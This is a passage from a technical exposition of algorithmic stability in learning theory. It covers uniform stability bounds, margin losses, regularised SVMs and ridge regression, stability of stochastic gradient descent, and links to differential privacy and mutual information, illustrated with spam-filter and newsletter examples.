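When beta is 1/n, the margin falls like 1/sqrt(n), as it does for a predictor fixed in advance. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm "stable" only if its beta falls like 1/n. When beta is 1/n^(3/4), the margin still falls, but a hundred times as much data reduces it only by a factor of about three. When beta is 1/sqrt(n), the margin stays near 4.9 however much data the company collects, which makes the bound vacuous because the loss is never above 1. With 10,000 examples, the bound is vacuous for any beta above about 0.002.

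The first step of the proof doesn't have this problem, because its bound of 2 beta on the expected gap still goes to zero as n grows if beta is 1/sqrt(n). *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) makes the same comparison for gamma and finds that, at a fixed confidence level, the stability term in the 2002 bound is larger than the bound on the expected gap by a factor of order sqrt(n).

That factor comes from McDiarmid's inequality. The proof allows each of the n examples to move the gap by the full 4 beta, and n independent movements of that size typically add up to order beta × sqrt(n). The average gap would still be small, but the proof makes no further use of the reason why. Mathematicians have since removed almost all of the factor with more careful arguments.

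### Classifiers and the margin loss

The theorem gives no useful bound for classifiers that output only a label. A spam filter of this kind has a loss of 0 or 1 at every point, so removing a training example either leaves the loss at a point unchanged or changes it by 1, and beta can only be 0 or 1.

If beta is 0, removing a training example never changes any label the filter assigns, and neither does replacing one. Since replacing examples one at a time can turn any training set into any other of the same size, the algorithm must return the same filter for every training set. Any algorithm that sometimes returns a different filter has beta equal to 1, even if one email almost never makes a difference. At n = 10,000, the theorem then gives an upper bound on the probability of a wrong label of about 492 plus the training error.

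Most classifiers calculate a numerical score before they return a label. Suppose a spam filter gives email x the score f(x) and flags it as spam if the score is positive. Let y be the correct label, +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Then y × f(x) is positive when the filter is right, and its size measures the filter's confidence. Removing one training email might move a score from 0.001 to −0.001, which reverses the label but hardly changes the score.

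To use this, Bousquet and Elisseeff replaced the 0–1 loss with a *margin loss*, which falls gradually as the score moves to the correct side. For a width theta, chosen in advance, the loss is

- 1 if y × f(x) is zero or negative
- 1 − y × f(x)/theta if y × f(x) is between 0 and theta
- 0 if y × f(x) is theta or more.

Bousquet and Elisseeff credit the general idea of smoothing the error count to Gábor Lugosi and Mirosław Pawlak, who used estimated probabilities in place of counted errors.

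Let b be the most that removing one example can change the score of any email. The margin loss has a slope of at most 1/theta, so it changes by at most b/theta, and the algorithm has uniform stability b/theta for this loss. The margin loss is also never less than the 0–1 loss, so any limit on its average for new emails also limits the probability of a wrong label. If R_theta is the average margin loss on the training emails, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

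R ≤ R_theta + 2b/theta + (4nb/theta + 1) × sqrt(ln(1/delta) / (2n)),

where R is the probability that the filter mislabels a new email.

For example, suppose a program rates the similarity of any two emails between 0 and 1. A filter scores a new email by adding up its similarities to the stored spam, subtracting its similarities to the stored legitimate mail, and dividing by the number of stored emails. The score is an average of numbers between −1 and 1, so removing one stored email changes it by at most 2/n, which makes b 0.0002. Suppose half of the mail is spam, and a typical email has a similarity of 0.9 to mail of its own kind and 0.1 to the other kind. Its score is then 0.4 on the correct side of zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, say that the filter mislabels 3% of the training emails and gives each of the others this score.

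| Theta | Training margin loss | Margin | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.72 |

A small theta makes the loss steep and therefore unstable, while a large theta penalises emails that the filter labels correctly but with too little confidence. The best value here is 0.4, the score of the typical email.

The company would learn this value only by looking at its data, but the formula requires theta to be chosen beforehand. It could name ten widths in advance, including 0.4, and give each a tenth of the failure probability, as in the Occam bound. This raises the bound at 0.4 from 0.29 to 0.37. Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a version that holds for every width at once, but it multiplies b by e, about 2.72, and adds a further term, and it is vacuous for this filter.

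### A stable algorithm that learns nothing

An algorithm that ignores its data learns nothing, but it is as stable as possible. If it always returns the filter that never flags anything, beta is 0 and the theorem gives a valid margin of 0.012, the same as Hoeffding's inequality.

Kearns and Ron had already warned that stability can conflict with learning well. Their example, put in terms of spam, has two very different filters, one with slightly lower true risk than the other. An algorithm that minimises training error may choose the slightly worse filter while it has few emails, but must eventually switch to the better one as more arrive. When it switches, it replaces the whole filter because of a single added email. An algorithm that never switched would be more stable, but it could be stuck with the worse filter.

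In the newsletter example, a more stable prediction has a smaller margin but can have a larger training error. Instead of predicting the mean, the company could predict the number halfway between the mean and 0.5. This halves beta, and the margin falls from 0.061 to 0.037. If the company always predicts 0.5, the margin is 0.012. If every newsletter has an open rate of 0.9, the mean has no training error and a bound of 0.061, the halfway prediction of 0.7 has a bound of 0.237, and the constant prediction of 0.5 has a bound of 0.412. If every open rate is 0.52, the order reverses. The constant prediction then has a training error of 0.02 and a bound of 0.032, about half the bound for the mean.

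## How penalising complexity makes learning stable

The mean, which minimises the training error under squared loss, is more stable than the median, which minimises it under absolute loss and is not stable. The difference comes from the shape of the training error near its lowest point. If many predictors do almost equally well, removing one example can move the lowest point a long way.

### Flat training error

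Suppose a company predicts the fraction of recipients who will open a newsletter by multiplying the frequency of one word by a weight w. The word makes up 1% of one training newsletter, which every recipient opened, and appears in none of the other 9,999. Under squared loss, w affects only one term of the training error, (0.01w − 1)², so the best weight is 100. Without that newsletter, every w gives the same training error. If the company breaks the tie by choosing w = 0, its prediction for a newsletter consisting entirely of that word drops from 100 to 0. If the word had made up 0.1% of the training newsletter, the prediction would have dropped from 1,000 to 0. The drop grows without limit as the word's share of that newsletter shrinks, so no finite beta covers every such case.

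In *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability*, Bounja, Laayouni and Sakat (2026) reduce the problem to the function ½(εx − 1)². As ε shrinks towards zero, the function flattens towards the constant ½, but its minimiser, x = 1/ε, goes to infinity. They point out that predictors with very many parameters often have directions in which the training error is flat. Zhao describes the minimiser in such cases as moving along a nearly flat valley.

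The mean avoids this because the average squared difference from a prediction p is a bowl-shaped curve that rises by exactly (p − mean)² as p moves away from the mean. One example out of 10,000 can tilt the curve only slightly, so its lowest point hardly moves. Adding a penalty can give the same bowl shape to a training error that lacks it.

### Curvature from a penalty

Let w now be a list of weights, one per feature, and let ||w||², the squared *norm*, be the sum of their squares. Instead of the training error alone, the algorithm minimises

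training error + lambda × ||w||².

In the newsletter example with lambda = 0.01, the best weight falls from 100 to about 0.0001, so removing the newsletter changes almost nothing. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) traces regularisation to work on unstable equations. Jacques Hadamard recognised in 1902 that a well-posed problem needs a stable solution, and Andrey Tikhonov, after whom the method is often named, made it widely known in the 1940s.

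The penalty works because it is curved. At the point a fraction t of the way from w to another weight list v, the squared norm equals

(1 − t)||w||² + t||v||² − t(1 − t)||v − w||².

The first two terms give the straight line between the values at w and v, and the last term is how far the curve lies below that line. If the loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, then J, the quantity being minimised, lies at least lambda × t(1 − t)||v − w||² below the line between its own values at w and v. This makes J strongly convex.

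A strongly convex function must rise steeply on every side of its lowest point. Let w be that point and v any other. Because J is lowest at w, its value at the point between them is at least J(w), so

J(w) ≤ (1 − t)J(w) + tJ(v) − lambda × t(1 − t)||v − w||².

Subtracting (1 − t)J(w) from both sides and dividing by t gives J(v) ≥ J(w) + lambda(1 − t)||v − w||². Letting t tend to zero gives J(v) ≥ J(w) + lambda||v − w||².

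### The stability proof

The result also depends on two other quantities. *Sigma* is the most that the loss can change when the prediction changes by one unit. *Kappa* is the greatest length of any input, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared features. A prediction is a weighted sum of the features, so the predictions of w and v for the same input differ by at most kappa × ||v − w||.

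Let w minimise the objective J on all n examples, let v minimise the objective J_i, which leaves out example i, and let d = ||v − w||. Bousquet and Elisseeff divide by n in both objectives, so J and J_i differ only in the term for example i. This is harmless because their theorem uses the smaller training set only as an intermediate step in comparing two sets of n examples.

**Comparing the minimisers.** Both objectives are strongly convex, so each rises by at least lambda × d² between its own lowest point and the other's:

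J(v) − J(w) ≥ lambda × d² and J_i(w) − J_i(v) ≥ lambda × d².

When we add these inequalities, everything that J and J_i share cancels. Only the loss on example i remains:

(loss of v on example i − loss of w on example i)/n ≥ 2 lambda × d².

**Bounding the distance.** The predictions of v and w for example i differ by at most kappa × d, so their losses differ by at most sigma × kappa × d. Therefore 2 lambda × d² ≤ sigma × kappa × d/n, and dividing by d gives

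d ≤ sigma × kappa/(2 lambda n).

**Returning to the loss.** At any new point the losses of v and w also differ by at most sigma × kappa × d. Substituting the limit on d gives

beta ≤ sigma² kappa²/(2 lambda n).

With lambda fixed, beta falls like 1/n, which is the rate required for the stability bound. The proof does not use the number of features. It also proves more than uniform stability, because it limits how far the weights themselves move. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) call this stronger property argument stability in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*.

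The earlier prediction halfway between the mean and 0.5 is an example of the method, because it minimises the average squared difference plus a penalty of lambda × (p − 0.5)², with lambda = 1.

### The support vector machine

A support vector machine gives an email a score f(x), which is a weighted sum, and labels the email by the sign of the score. The soft-margin version minimises the squared-norm penalty plus the average *hinge loss*, which is 1 − y × f(x) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A correctly labelled email still adds to the loss if its score is less than 1 from zero. The hinge loss is convex and its slope is at most 1 in absolute value, so sigma is 1.

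For inputs of length at most kappa, removing one training email changes any score by at most kappa²/(2 lambda n). The margin loss with theta = 1 is the hinge loss capped at 1, so Bousquet and Elisseeff can put this score change into their bound for classifiers. With probability at least 1 − delta, the chance of mislabelling a new email is at most the training margin loss plus

kappa²/(lambda n) + (1 + 2 kappa²/lambda) × sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2n)).

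With kappa = 1, n = 10,000 and delta = 0.05, this gap bound is 0.037 for lambda = 1, 0.26 for lambda = 0.1 and 2.47 for lambda = 0.01. The bound is vacuous for any lambda below about 0.025. In general, lambda must be well above 1/sqrt(n), which is 0.01 here, for the bound to be useful.

*Foundations of Machine Learning* applies the theorem to the hinge loss without the cap. The largest possible loss is then greater than 1, and the bound on the gap at lambda = 0.1 rises to 0.30.

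Most support vector machines also add to the score a constant that the penalty does not cover. The proof does not limit how much this constant can change when one training example changes, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their result holds for machines that include it.

### What a larger penalty costs

At lambda = 1 the gap bound is only 0.037, but the penalty keeps the weights, and therefore the scores, small. Moving the weights a small step further from zero lowers the average hinge loss by at most kappa times the step and raises the penalty by 2 lambda × ||w|| times the step. The algorithm therefore never returns weights with a norm above kappa/(2 lambda), which is 0.5 here. No score is more than 0.5 from zero, so every email has a margin loss of at least 0.5. The bound on the true risk can't be lower than 0.5 + 0.037 = 0.537, whatever the data.

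An example shows the trade-off. Suppose a company describes each email by how many links and capital letters it has, relative to the average. In 80% of mail, links alone distinguish spam, with input (1, 0), from legitimate mail, with input (−1, 0). In the other 20%, spam has few links but many capitals, (−0.6, 0.8), and legitimate mail has the reverse, (0.6, −0.8). Every input has length 1. If the training emails have exactly these proportions, the support vector machine gives the following results.

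| Lambda | Training emails mislabelled | Training margin loss | Gap bound | Bound on true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.728 | 0.037 | 0.765 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.094 | 0.294 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.192 | 0.258 | 0.450 |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0 | 0.627 | 0.627 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0 | 2.470 | 2.470 |

At lambda = 1 and 0.3, the filter relies on links and gets every awkward email wrong. At 0.1 it narrowly gets them right, and at 0.04 its weights are (1, 2), which put every email's score exactly 1 from zero on the correct side. The lowest bound in the table is for a filter that is wrong on a fifth of all mail, while the perfect filter's bound is more than twice as high. With a million emails, the gap bounds are about ten times smaller and the lowest bound is 0.062, at lambda = 0.04.

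Rosasco and Poggio (2011), in *Stability of Tikhonov Regularization*, describe the same tension. With lambda fixed, the gap bound shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), but more data should also allow a smaller lambda, and if lambda shrinks too fast the bound becomes trivial. As with the width theta, the company must either choose lambda before looking at its data or split delta among the five values in the table, which raises the gap bounds by about a quarter.

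*Understanding Machine Learning* balances the two costs directly, for the true risk averaged over samples. Take any weights w*, such as (1, 2) in the example. The algorithm minimises training error plus penalty, so its training error is at most that of w* plus lambda × ||w*||². *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) calls the loss of accuracy that a penalty causes "regularization bias" and limits it in the same way. Adding a limit on the average gap gives

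average true risk ≤ true risk of w* + lambda × ||w*||² + 2 sigma² kappa²/(lambda n).

The second term grows with lambda and the third shrinks. For w* = (1, 2) the squared norm is 5, the best lambda is about 0.0063, and the average hinge loss on new mail is at most 0.063. At that lambda the high-probability bound is 3.9. However, *Algorithmic Stability I* has since proved a high-probability bound whose stability term is of order 1/(lambda n) at a fixed confidence level, the same order as in the averaged result. The formula for the best lambda requires the norm of a good predictor, which nobody knows beforehand, so practitioners usually tune lambda on held-out data.

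### Small norm, not few parameters

The penalty measures complexity by the norm of the weights, not their number. A filter with a single weight of 10 has norm 10, while a filter with 10,000 weights of 0.01 each has norm 1 and so counts as simpler. *Foundations of Machine Learning* describes lambda as a complexity setting because a larger lambda forces a smaller norm. The method resembles structural risk minimisation over classes of growing norm, but it never has to calculate the complexity of a class.

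The norm depends on the scale of the features. Suppose the company divides its capital-letter feature by ten. Awkward spam now has the input (−0.6, 0.08), and the perfect filter needs the weights (1, 20) instead of (1, 2). It gives every email the same score as before, but its squared norm has risen from 5 to 401. Kappa is still 1, because the ordinary emails have not changed. The gap bound for any given lambda is therefore the same, but the penalty on the perfect filter is now much larger.

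Many support vector machines replace the list of features with a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the inputs' feature lists. The proof still works when these lists are infinitely long, with kappa² as the largest value of k(x, x), because a predictor's score at x is at most its norm times sqrt(k(x, x)). For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1 for every input, so kappa is 1 even though the feature lists are infinite.

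With such a kernel, a predictor's scores for x and x′ can differ by at most its norm times sqrt(2 − 2k(x, x′)), so a predictor of small norm must give similar scores to similar inputs. If two emails have a similarity of 0.98, a filter that scores one at +1 and the other at −1 needs a norm of at least 10. If their similarity is 0, a norm of 1.42 is enough. At lambda = 0.1 a support vector machine never returns a norm above 3.2, because the all-zero filter has a hinge loss of 1 and the penalty alone would exceed 1 at any larger norm. It therefore cannot score the two similar emails at +1 and −1. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the kernel's measure of similarity suits the problem.

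Small norm is still linked to stability when lambda shrinks to zero and the predictor fits the training data exactly. The penalised solution then approaches the smallest-norm predictor among the possibly many that fit exactly. *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution* (2020) shows that this predictor also minimises a bound on a leave-one-out form of stability, averaged over samples.

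### Ridge regression

*Ridge regression* combines the squared-norm penalty with squared loss. For a single feature, the best weight is the sum of x × y over the examples, divided by the sum of x² plus lambda × n. The lambda × n in the denominator keeps the weight from becoming enormous when the feature is almost always zero, as with the rare word.

The stability proof does not apply directly to squared loss, because the slope of the loss is twice the prediction error, which can grow without limit. Bousquet and Elisseeff set sigma to 2 for outcomes between 0 and 1, but this is correct only if the predictions also stay between 0 and 1, which the penalty does not guarantee. Predicting 0 everywhere gives an average loss of at most 1 and no penalty. The learned w minimises loss plus penalty, so lambda × ||w||² is at most 1. This limits predictions only to kappa/sqrt(lambda) in size, which is about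 3.2 for kappa = 1 and lambda = 0.1.

*Foundations of Machine Learning* states the condition openly, as a limit M on the squared loss of every predictor that the algorithm returns. Sigma is then 2 × sqrt(M), and the gap bound is

4M kappa²/(lambda n) + (8M kappa²/lambda + M) × sqrt(ln(1/delta)/(2n)).

If predictions and outcomes both stay between 0 and 1, M is 1. With kappa = 1, the bound on the gap is then 0.11 for lambda = 1 and 0.995 for lambda = 0.1. If the company knows only that predictions are at most 3.2 in size, M rises to 17.3 and the bound at lambda = 0.1 is 17.2, which is practically vacuous.

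*Understanding Machine Learning* avoids the condition by using the limited rate at which the slope of the squared loss changes. When the training error is small, the slope at most training points is also small, so one example has little influence on the learned model. With kappa = 1 and lambda = 0.1, the average gap over samples is at most 9.6% of the average training error, however large the predictions are.

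### Other curved penalties

The squared norm is one of many penalties that make minimisation stable. Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, proved uniform stability for any penalty that is strongly convex on bounded domains. This includes penalties that raise the absolute value of each weight to a power p and add the results, when p is above 1 and at most 2. The curvature that Liu and colleagues calculate for these penalties contains the factor p − 1, so it vanishes at p = 1, the penalty used by the lasso, a method for finding sparse predictors.

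Bousquet and Elisseeff also treat an algorithm that returns a mixture of predictors. The algorithm assigns a share to each predictor in a class, and the mixture's loss is the average of the predictors' losses, weighted by their shares. The user fixes prior shares before seeing the data, and the penalty is lambda times the *relative entropy*, which measures how far the final shares are from the prior ones. This penalty is also curved when distance is measured as the total change in the shares, and much the same proof gives beta ≤ M²/(lambda n). For losses between 0 and 1, the gap bound is 0.061 at lambda = 1 and 0.50 at lambda = 0.1, whether the mixture covers ten predictors or infinitely many.

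"Simple" here means close to the prior shares. Putting everything on one predictor whose prior share is p(h) gives a relative entropy of ln(1/p(h)), the same quantity as in the Occam bound. A large lambda weakens the preference for predictors with low training error, because each predictor's final share is proportional to its prior share times exp(−training error/lambda). If two filters have equal prior shares and training errors of 3% and 5%, the better one gets 1.02 times the share of the other at lambda = 1 and 1.22 times at lambda = 0.1. At lambda = 0.01 it gets 7.4 times the share, but the gap bound is then 4.9.

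## Stability from few training steps and added noise

In the rare-word example, a penalty made learning stable by keeping the word's weight near 0.0001 instead of 100. Brief training has a similar effect without any penalty. Most neural networks learn by some form of *stochastic gradient descent*, which starts from an initial list of weights. At each step it draws one training example at random and calculates the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss on that example rises as each weight increases. It then multiplies the gradient by a small *step size* and subtracts the result from the weights. With n examples, n steps make one pass over the data.

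Only one newsletter in 10,000 contains the rare word, so only that newsletter moves the word's weight. If the weight starts at 0 and the step size is 0.01, each draw of the newsletter adds about 0.0002, and after ten passes the weight is about 0.002. Removing that newsletter from the training data then changes the prediction for a newsletter consisting entirely of the rare word by about 0.002, not by 100. The weight would need about 350,000 passes to get halfway to 100.

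### Two runs side by side

The stability proof for penalties compares two minimisers, so it does not cover training that stops early. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) instead compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent on training sets that differ in one example. Both runs start from the same weights and, at each step, draw the example at the same position in their training sets. The runs are identical until they draw the differing example, after which the proof tracks the distance between the two sets of weights.

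Because the algorithm makes random draws, gamma is now the most that replacing one training example can change the average loss over those draws at any point. Swapping examples as in Bousquet and Elisseeff's proof shows that the expected generalisation gap is at most gamma.

The proof assumes that the loss is a convex function of the weights, with a slope of at most L. It also assumes that the loss is *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes by at most C when the weights move by one unit. The step size alpha must be at most 2/C.

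In most steps, both runs draw the same example. Suppose there is a single weight, with value v in one run and a larger value w in the other. By convexity, the slope at w is at least the slope at v, and by smoothness it is larger by at most C(w − v). The step therefore subtracts between 0 and alpha × C(w − v) from the difference w − v. Since alpha × C is at most 2, the distance between the two values does not grow. The same holds for any number of weights.

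With probability 1/n, the runs draw the example in which the training sets differ. Each run then moves by at most alpha × L, so the distance grows by at most 2 alpha × L. On average the distance grows by at most 2 alpha × L/n per step, and the loss at any point changes by at most L times the distance. Adding up the steps gives

gamma ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of the step sizes).

With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and n = 10,000, the bound on the expected gap is 0.02 after one pass over the data and 0.2 after ten. After fifty passes it reaches 1 and is vacuous. The bound does not depend on the number of weights. It halves if the algorithm returns the average of the weights from all steps instead of the final weights.

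Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, constructed smooth convex losses for which gamma grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes, so the bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor without further assumptions. They add that in practice, longer training does not usually worsen performance on new data. For predictors that are weighted sums of features, they proved that an averaged form of stability stays of order 1/n however long training lasts. This requires small steps and data that vary enough in every direction they occupy, but the penalty can be as weak as order 1/n⁴.

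All these bounds limit the average gap. The 2002 theorem is vacuous when gamma is as large as 0.02, so a useful high-probability bound needs a sharper theorem.

### Early stopping as a preference for nearby weights

For an exact minimiser with the penalty lambda × ||w||², the bound on gamma was sigma² kappa²/(lambda n). Here sigma kappa is the largest slope of the loss in the weights, so it corresponds to L. The two bounds are equal when the step sizes sum to 1/(2 lambda). With n = 10,000, one pass with a step size of 0.01 therefore has the same stability bound as a penalty with lambda = 0.005, and ten passes match lambda = 0.0005.

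Training for only a few steps also keeps the weights near their starting values, because each step moves them by at most alpha × L. If they start at zero, stopping early keeps their norm small, as the penalty does.

Stopping too early leaves the training error high. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to the weights with the lowest training error, and T the number of steps. Hardt and colleagues use a classical result of Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin to show that, on average, the training error of the averaged weights is at most D²/(2 alpha T) + L² alpha/2 above the lowest possible. Adding the stability bound for averaged weights, L² alpha T/n, limits how far the average true risk can exceed the average lowest training error. The table gives this limit for L = 1 and a step size alpha of 0.01.

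| Passes over the data | Limit if D = 1 | Limit if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 5.006 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.515 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.155 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.515 |

When good weights lie close to the starting point, one pass is about right. When they are ten times as far away, about seven passes give the lowest limit, 0.146. As with lambda, the best number of passes depends on a distance that nobody knows in advance.

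### Strongly convex and non-smooth losses

If the loss is strongly convex, the two runs move closer together whenever they draw the same example. The company that predicts the open rate of its next newsletter with a single number might now train on squared loss. A step of size 0.01 then moves the prediction 2% of the way towards the open rate drawn, so the distance between the runs shrinks by 2% when they draw the same newsletter. On average, they draw differing newsletters once in n steps, which adds at most 0.02 to the distance. The expected distance therefore never exceeds 0.02/(0.02n) = 1/n, however long training lasts. This is the replace-one limit found earlier for the mean.

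Hardt and colleagues prove that, with a squared-norm penalty and step sizes of at most 1/C, gamma is at most L²/(lambda n) for any number of steps. The algorithm must keep the weights within a fixed distance of zero, and L now includes the slope of the penalty. If the loss alone has a slope of at most 1 and is 1 when all weights are zero, the bound at lambda = 0.1 is about 0.003.

The hinge loss of the support vector machine is convex but not smooth, because its slope jumps where the loss reaches zero. Near that point, two training runs can move apart even when they draw the same example. For the loss |w| and a step size of 0.01, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018.

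*Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) showed that the expected distance is at most 4L × (alpha × sqrt(T) + alpha × T/n). With L = 1, one pass and the standard step size of 1/sqrt(n), the first term alone contributes 4, so the bound is vacuous. The paper also proved that the bound is tight up to a constant factor for some losses with at least 10,000 weights. A much smaller step size and much longer training solve the problem. For n = 10,000, taking n² steps (10,000 passes) with a step size of 0.00000025 gives a bound of 0.02 on the expected gap, and training can still reach a low training error if good weights are within distance 1 of the start.

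### Non-convex losses

The training loss of a neural network is not convex, so two runs on opposite sides of a hilltop can move apart even when they draw the same example. Smoothness only limits the growth of the distance between them to a factor of 1 + alpha × C per step. With alpha = 0.01 and C = 1, this limit allows one pass to multiply the distance by about 10^43.

Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by making the steps shrink. If step t has size c/t, the step sizes add up to only about c × ln T, and the growth factors multiply to about T^(cC). The random order of the examples also helps. The chance that the differing example comes up in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, so the runs usually stay identical through the early steps, which are the largest. The result, for losses between 0 and 1 and with q = cC, is

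gamma ≤ ((1 + 1/q)/(n − 1)) × (2cL²)^(1/(q+1)) × T^(q/(q+1)).

With c, C and L all equal to 1, the bound is 0.028 after one pass and 0.089 after ten. Raising C to 10 makes it 0.51 after one pass and vacuous after ten. The steps also shrink so fast that training nearly stops. Their sizes add up to 9.8 in the first pass and only 2.3 in the next nine combined, whereas a constant step size of 0.01 adds 100 in every pass.

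Zhang and colleagues improved the bound for shrinking steps over a wide range of training lengths, but for a constant step size they constructed a smooth non-convex loss for which gamma grows exponentially with the number of steps. A useful bound for networks trained in the usual way therefore needs more assumptions than a limited slope and smoothness. Ordinary gradient descent is even harder to bound because it uses all the examples at every step, so the example that differs between the two datasets affects the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability bound for it on non-convex losses.

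The exponential growth is a worst case. In experiments by Hardt and colleagues, the distance between two trained networks grew more slowly than the number of steps.

### Momentum, homogeneous networks and rounded weights

Practitioners often add *momentum*, which carries part of each step into the next. Hardt and colleagues suspected that this might speed up training but harm generalisation. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, proved that the harm is limited for smooth, convex, non-negative losses, even if their slopes are unbounded. Their measure of stability averages over training sets instead of taking the worst one. If each step keeps a fixed fraction m of the previous movement, momentum worsens the bound by a factor of at most order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2). Ignoring constants, this is about 32 for the common value m = 0.9 and 1,000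 for m = 0.99.

Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, relaxed the requirement for rapidly shrinking steps in non-convex training. A network is *homogeneous* of degree H if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^H. Many networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have this property. Scaling such a network's weights up or down never changes the sign of its output, so its labels depend only on the direction of the weight list. Ma and colleagues therefore tracked only this direction, whose effective step size is alpha × ||w||^(H−2). For H = 3, the norm ||w|| shrinks during training so that real steps of order 1/sqrt(t) change the direction like steps of order 1/t. Over 100,000 steps, step sizes of 1/sqrt(t) add up to about 630, compared with 12 for 1/t.

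The theorem measures losses after rescaling the weights to length 1, and it requires a slope limit and approximate smoothness. The labels must also be noisy, so that even the best direction has some loss, and the training loss must never fall below half of that best loss. The last condition excludes networks that fit noisy training data perfectly, which many large networks can do.

The usual proofs treat weights as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) studies convex, smooth losses with limited slope when every update is rounded to a multiple of a fixed spacing. Suppose the spacing is 0.01 and replacing one example changes the average update from 0.00499 to 0.00501. The first rounds to 0 and the second to 0.01, so if this happens at every step, the weights are 0 and 10 after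 1,000 steps. For gradient descent on all the examples, gamma therefore grows with the number of steps and does not shrink with n, which makes any stability bound vacuous. The expected gap for data with two possible values is still at most 2 alpha × L² × T/sqrt(n), because few training sets lie so close to a rounding threshold. Without rounding, it would be of order alpha × T/n, about a hundred times smaller at n = 10,000.

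Rounding affects stochastic gradient descent less, because the example that differs between the two training sets is used in only one step in n on average. The algorithm's gamma is of order T/n for a single weight and T²/n for several. If it rounds up or down at random, the expected gap can grow with the number of weights.

### Differential privacy

Random draws help stochastic gradient descent because they often leave the differing example out of the early steps. An algorithm can also hide the influence of each example by adding noise to its calculations. *Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people's records, limits this influence. An algorithm is epsilon-differentially private if replacing one training example multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most exp(epsilon). If epsilon is 0.1, the replacement makes no set of outputs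 more than about 10.5% more likely.

Privacy implies uniform stability. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss at any point is the sum, over all thresholds u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds u. Replacing one example can shrink each of these probabilities by a factor of at most exp(−epsilon), and therefore shrinks the average loss by at most the same factor. The average loss can thus fall by at most 1 − exp(−epsilon). By swapping the two training sets, we get the same limit on how much it can rise, so

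gamma ≤ 1 − exp(−epsilon).

This is 0.095 for epsilon = 0.1 and 0.01 for epsilon = 0.01. The proof doesn't assume convexity or smoothness, so it also covers neural networks.

Stability does not imply privacy, because stability limits only how much the loss changes, while privacy limits how much the probability of any output changes. For example, the mean of 10,000 open rates has a gamma of 0.0001, but it is not private for any epsilon. Replacing one rate with a different one gives a mean that had probability 0 before, and no finite multiple of 0 is positive.

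The error added by privacy usually grows with the number of weights. Bassily and colleagues showed that a noisy version of stochastic gradient descent reaches the best possible rate for convex losses with limited slope, under a slightly relaxed definition of privacy that allows a tiny probability of failure. Its true risk exceeds the best by the usual term of order 1/sqrt(n) plus a privacy term of order sqrt(d)/(epsilon × n) for d weights, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 weights, 10,000 examples and epsilon = 0.1, the privacy term is about 0.1.

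### Mutual information

A memoriser generalises badly because its output depends too much on the training data. The *mutual information* I(S;W) between the training set S and the returned predictor W measures this dependence. It is the relative entropy between the distribution of W given S and the overall distribution of W, averaged over training sets. It is zero if the algorithm ignores its data, and large if W contains a lot of information about the examples in S.

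Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, used the idea to study analysts who look through many results and report the most striking one. They bounded the resulting bias by the information that the choice of result takes from the data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, extended the bound to infinite hypothesis classes. For losses between 0 and 1,

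expected gap ≤ sqrt(I(S;W)/(2n)).

The proof compares the real pair (S, W) with an artificial pair in which the predictor meets a fresh training set. In the artificial pair the predictor is fixed in advance, so by the calculation behind Hoeffding's inequality the mean of exp(s × gap) is at most exp(s²/(8n)) for any positive number s. A general inequality of Donsker and Varadhan says that the mean of any quantity F over the real pairs is at most I(S;W) plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(F) over the artificial ones. Taking F to be s × gap gives

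s × expected gap ≤ I(S;W) + s²/(8n).

Dividing by s and choosing s = sqrt(8n × I(S;W)) gives the bound.

If an algorithm chooses among K predictors, I(S;W) is at most ln K. For the 1,000 coin-tossing spam filters in the first section, the bound on the expected gap is 0.019, close to the actual gap of about 0.016.

Adding noise to the prediction lowers the information I(S;W). Suppose the company predicts the mean open rate plus normally distributed noise, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The mean of 10,000 rates has a standard deviation of at most 0.005. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, I(S;W) is at most ½ ln 2, or 0.35, and the bound on the expected gap is 0.0042. The noise raises the average absolute error by at most 0.004. Without noise, if open rates can take any value from 0 to 1, the information is infinite and the bound gives no limit on the gap. Uniform stability still limits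 the expected gap of the plain mean to 0.0001.

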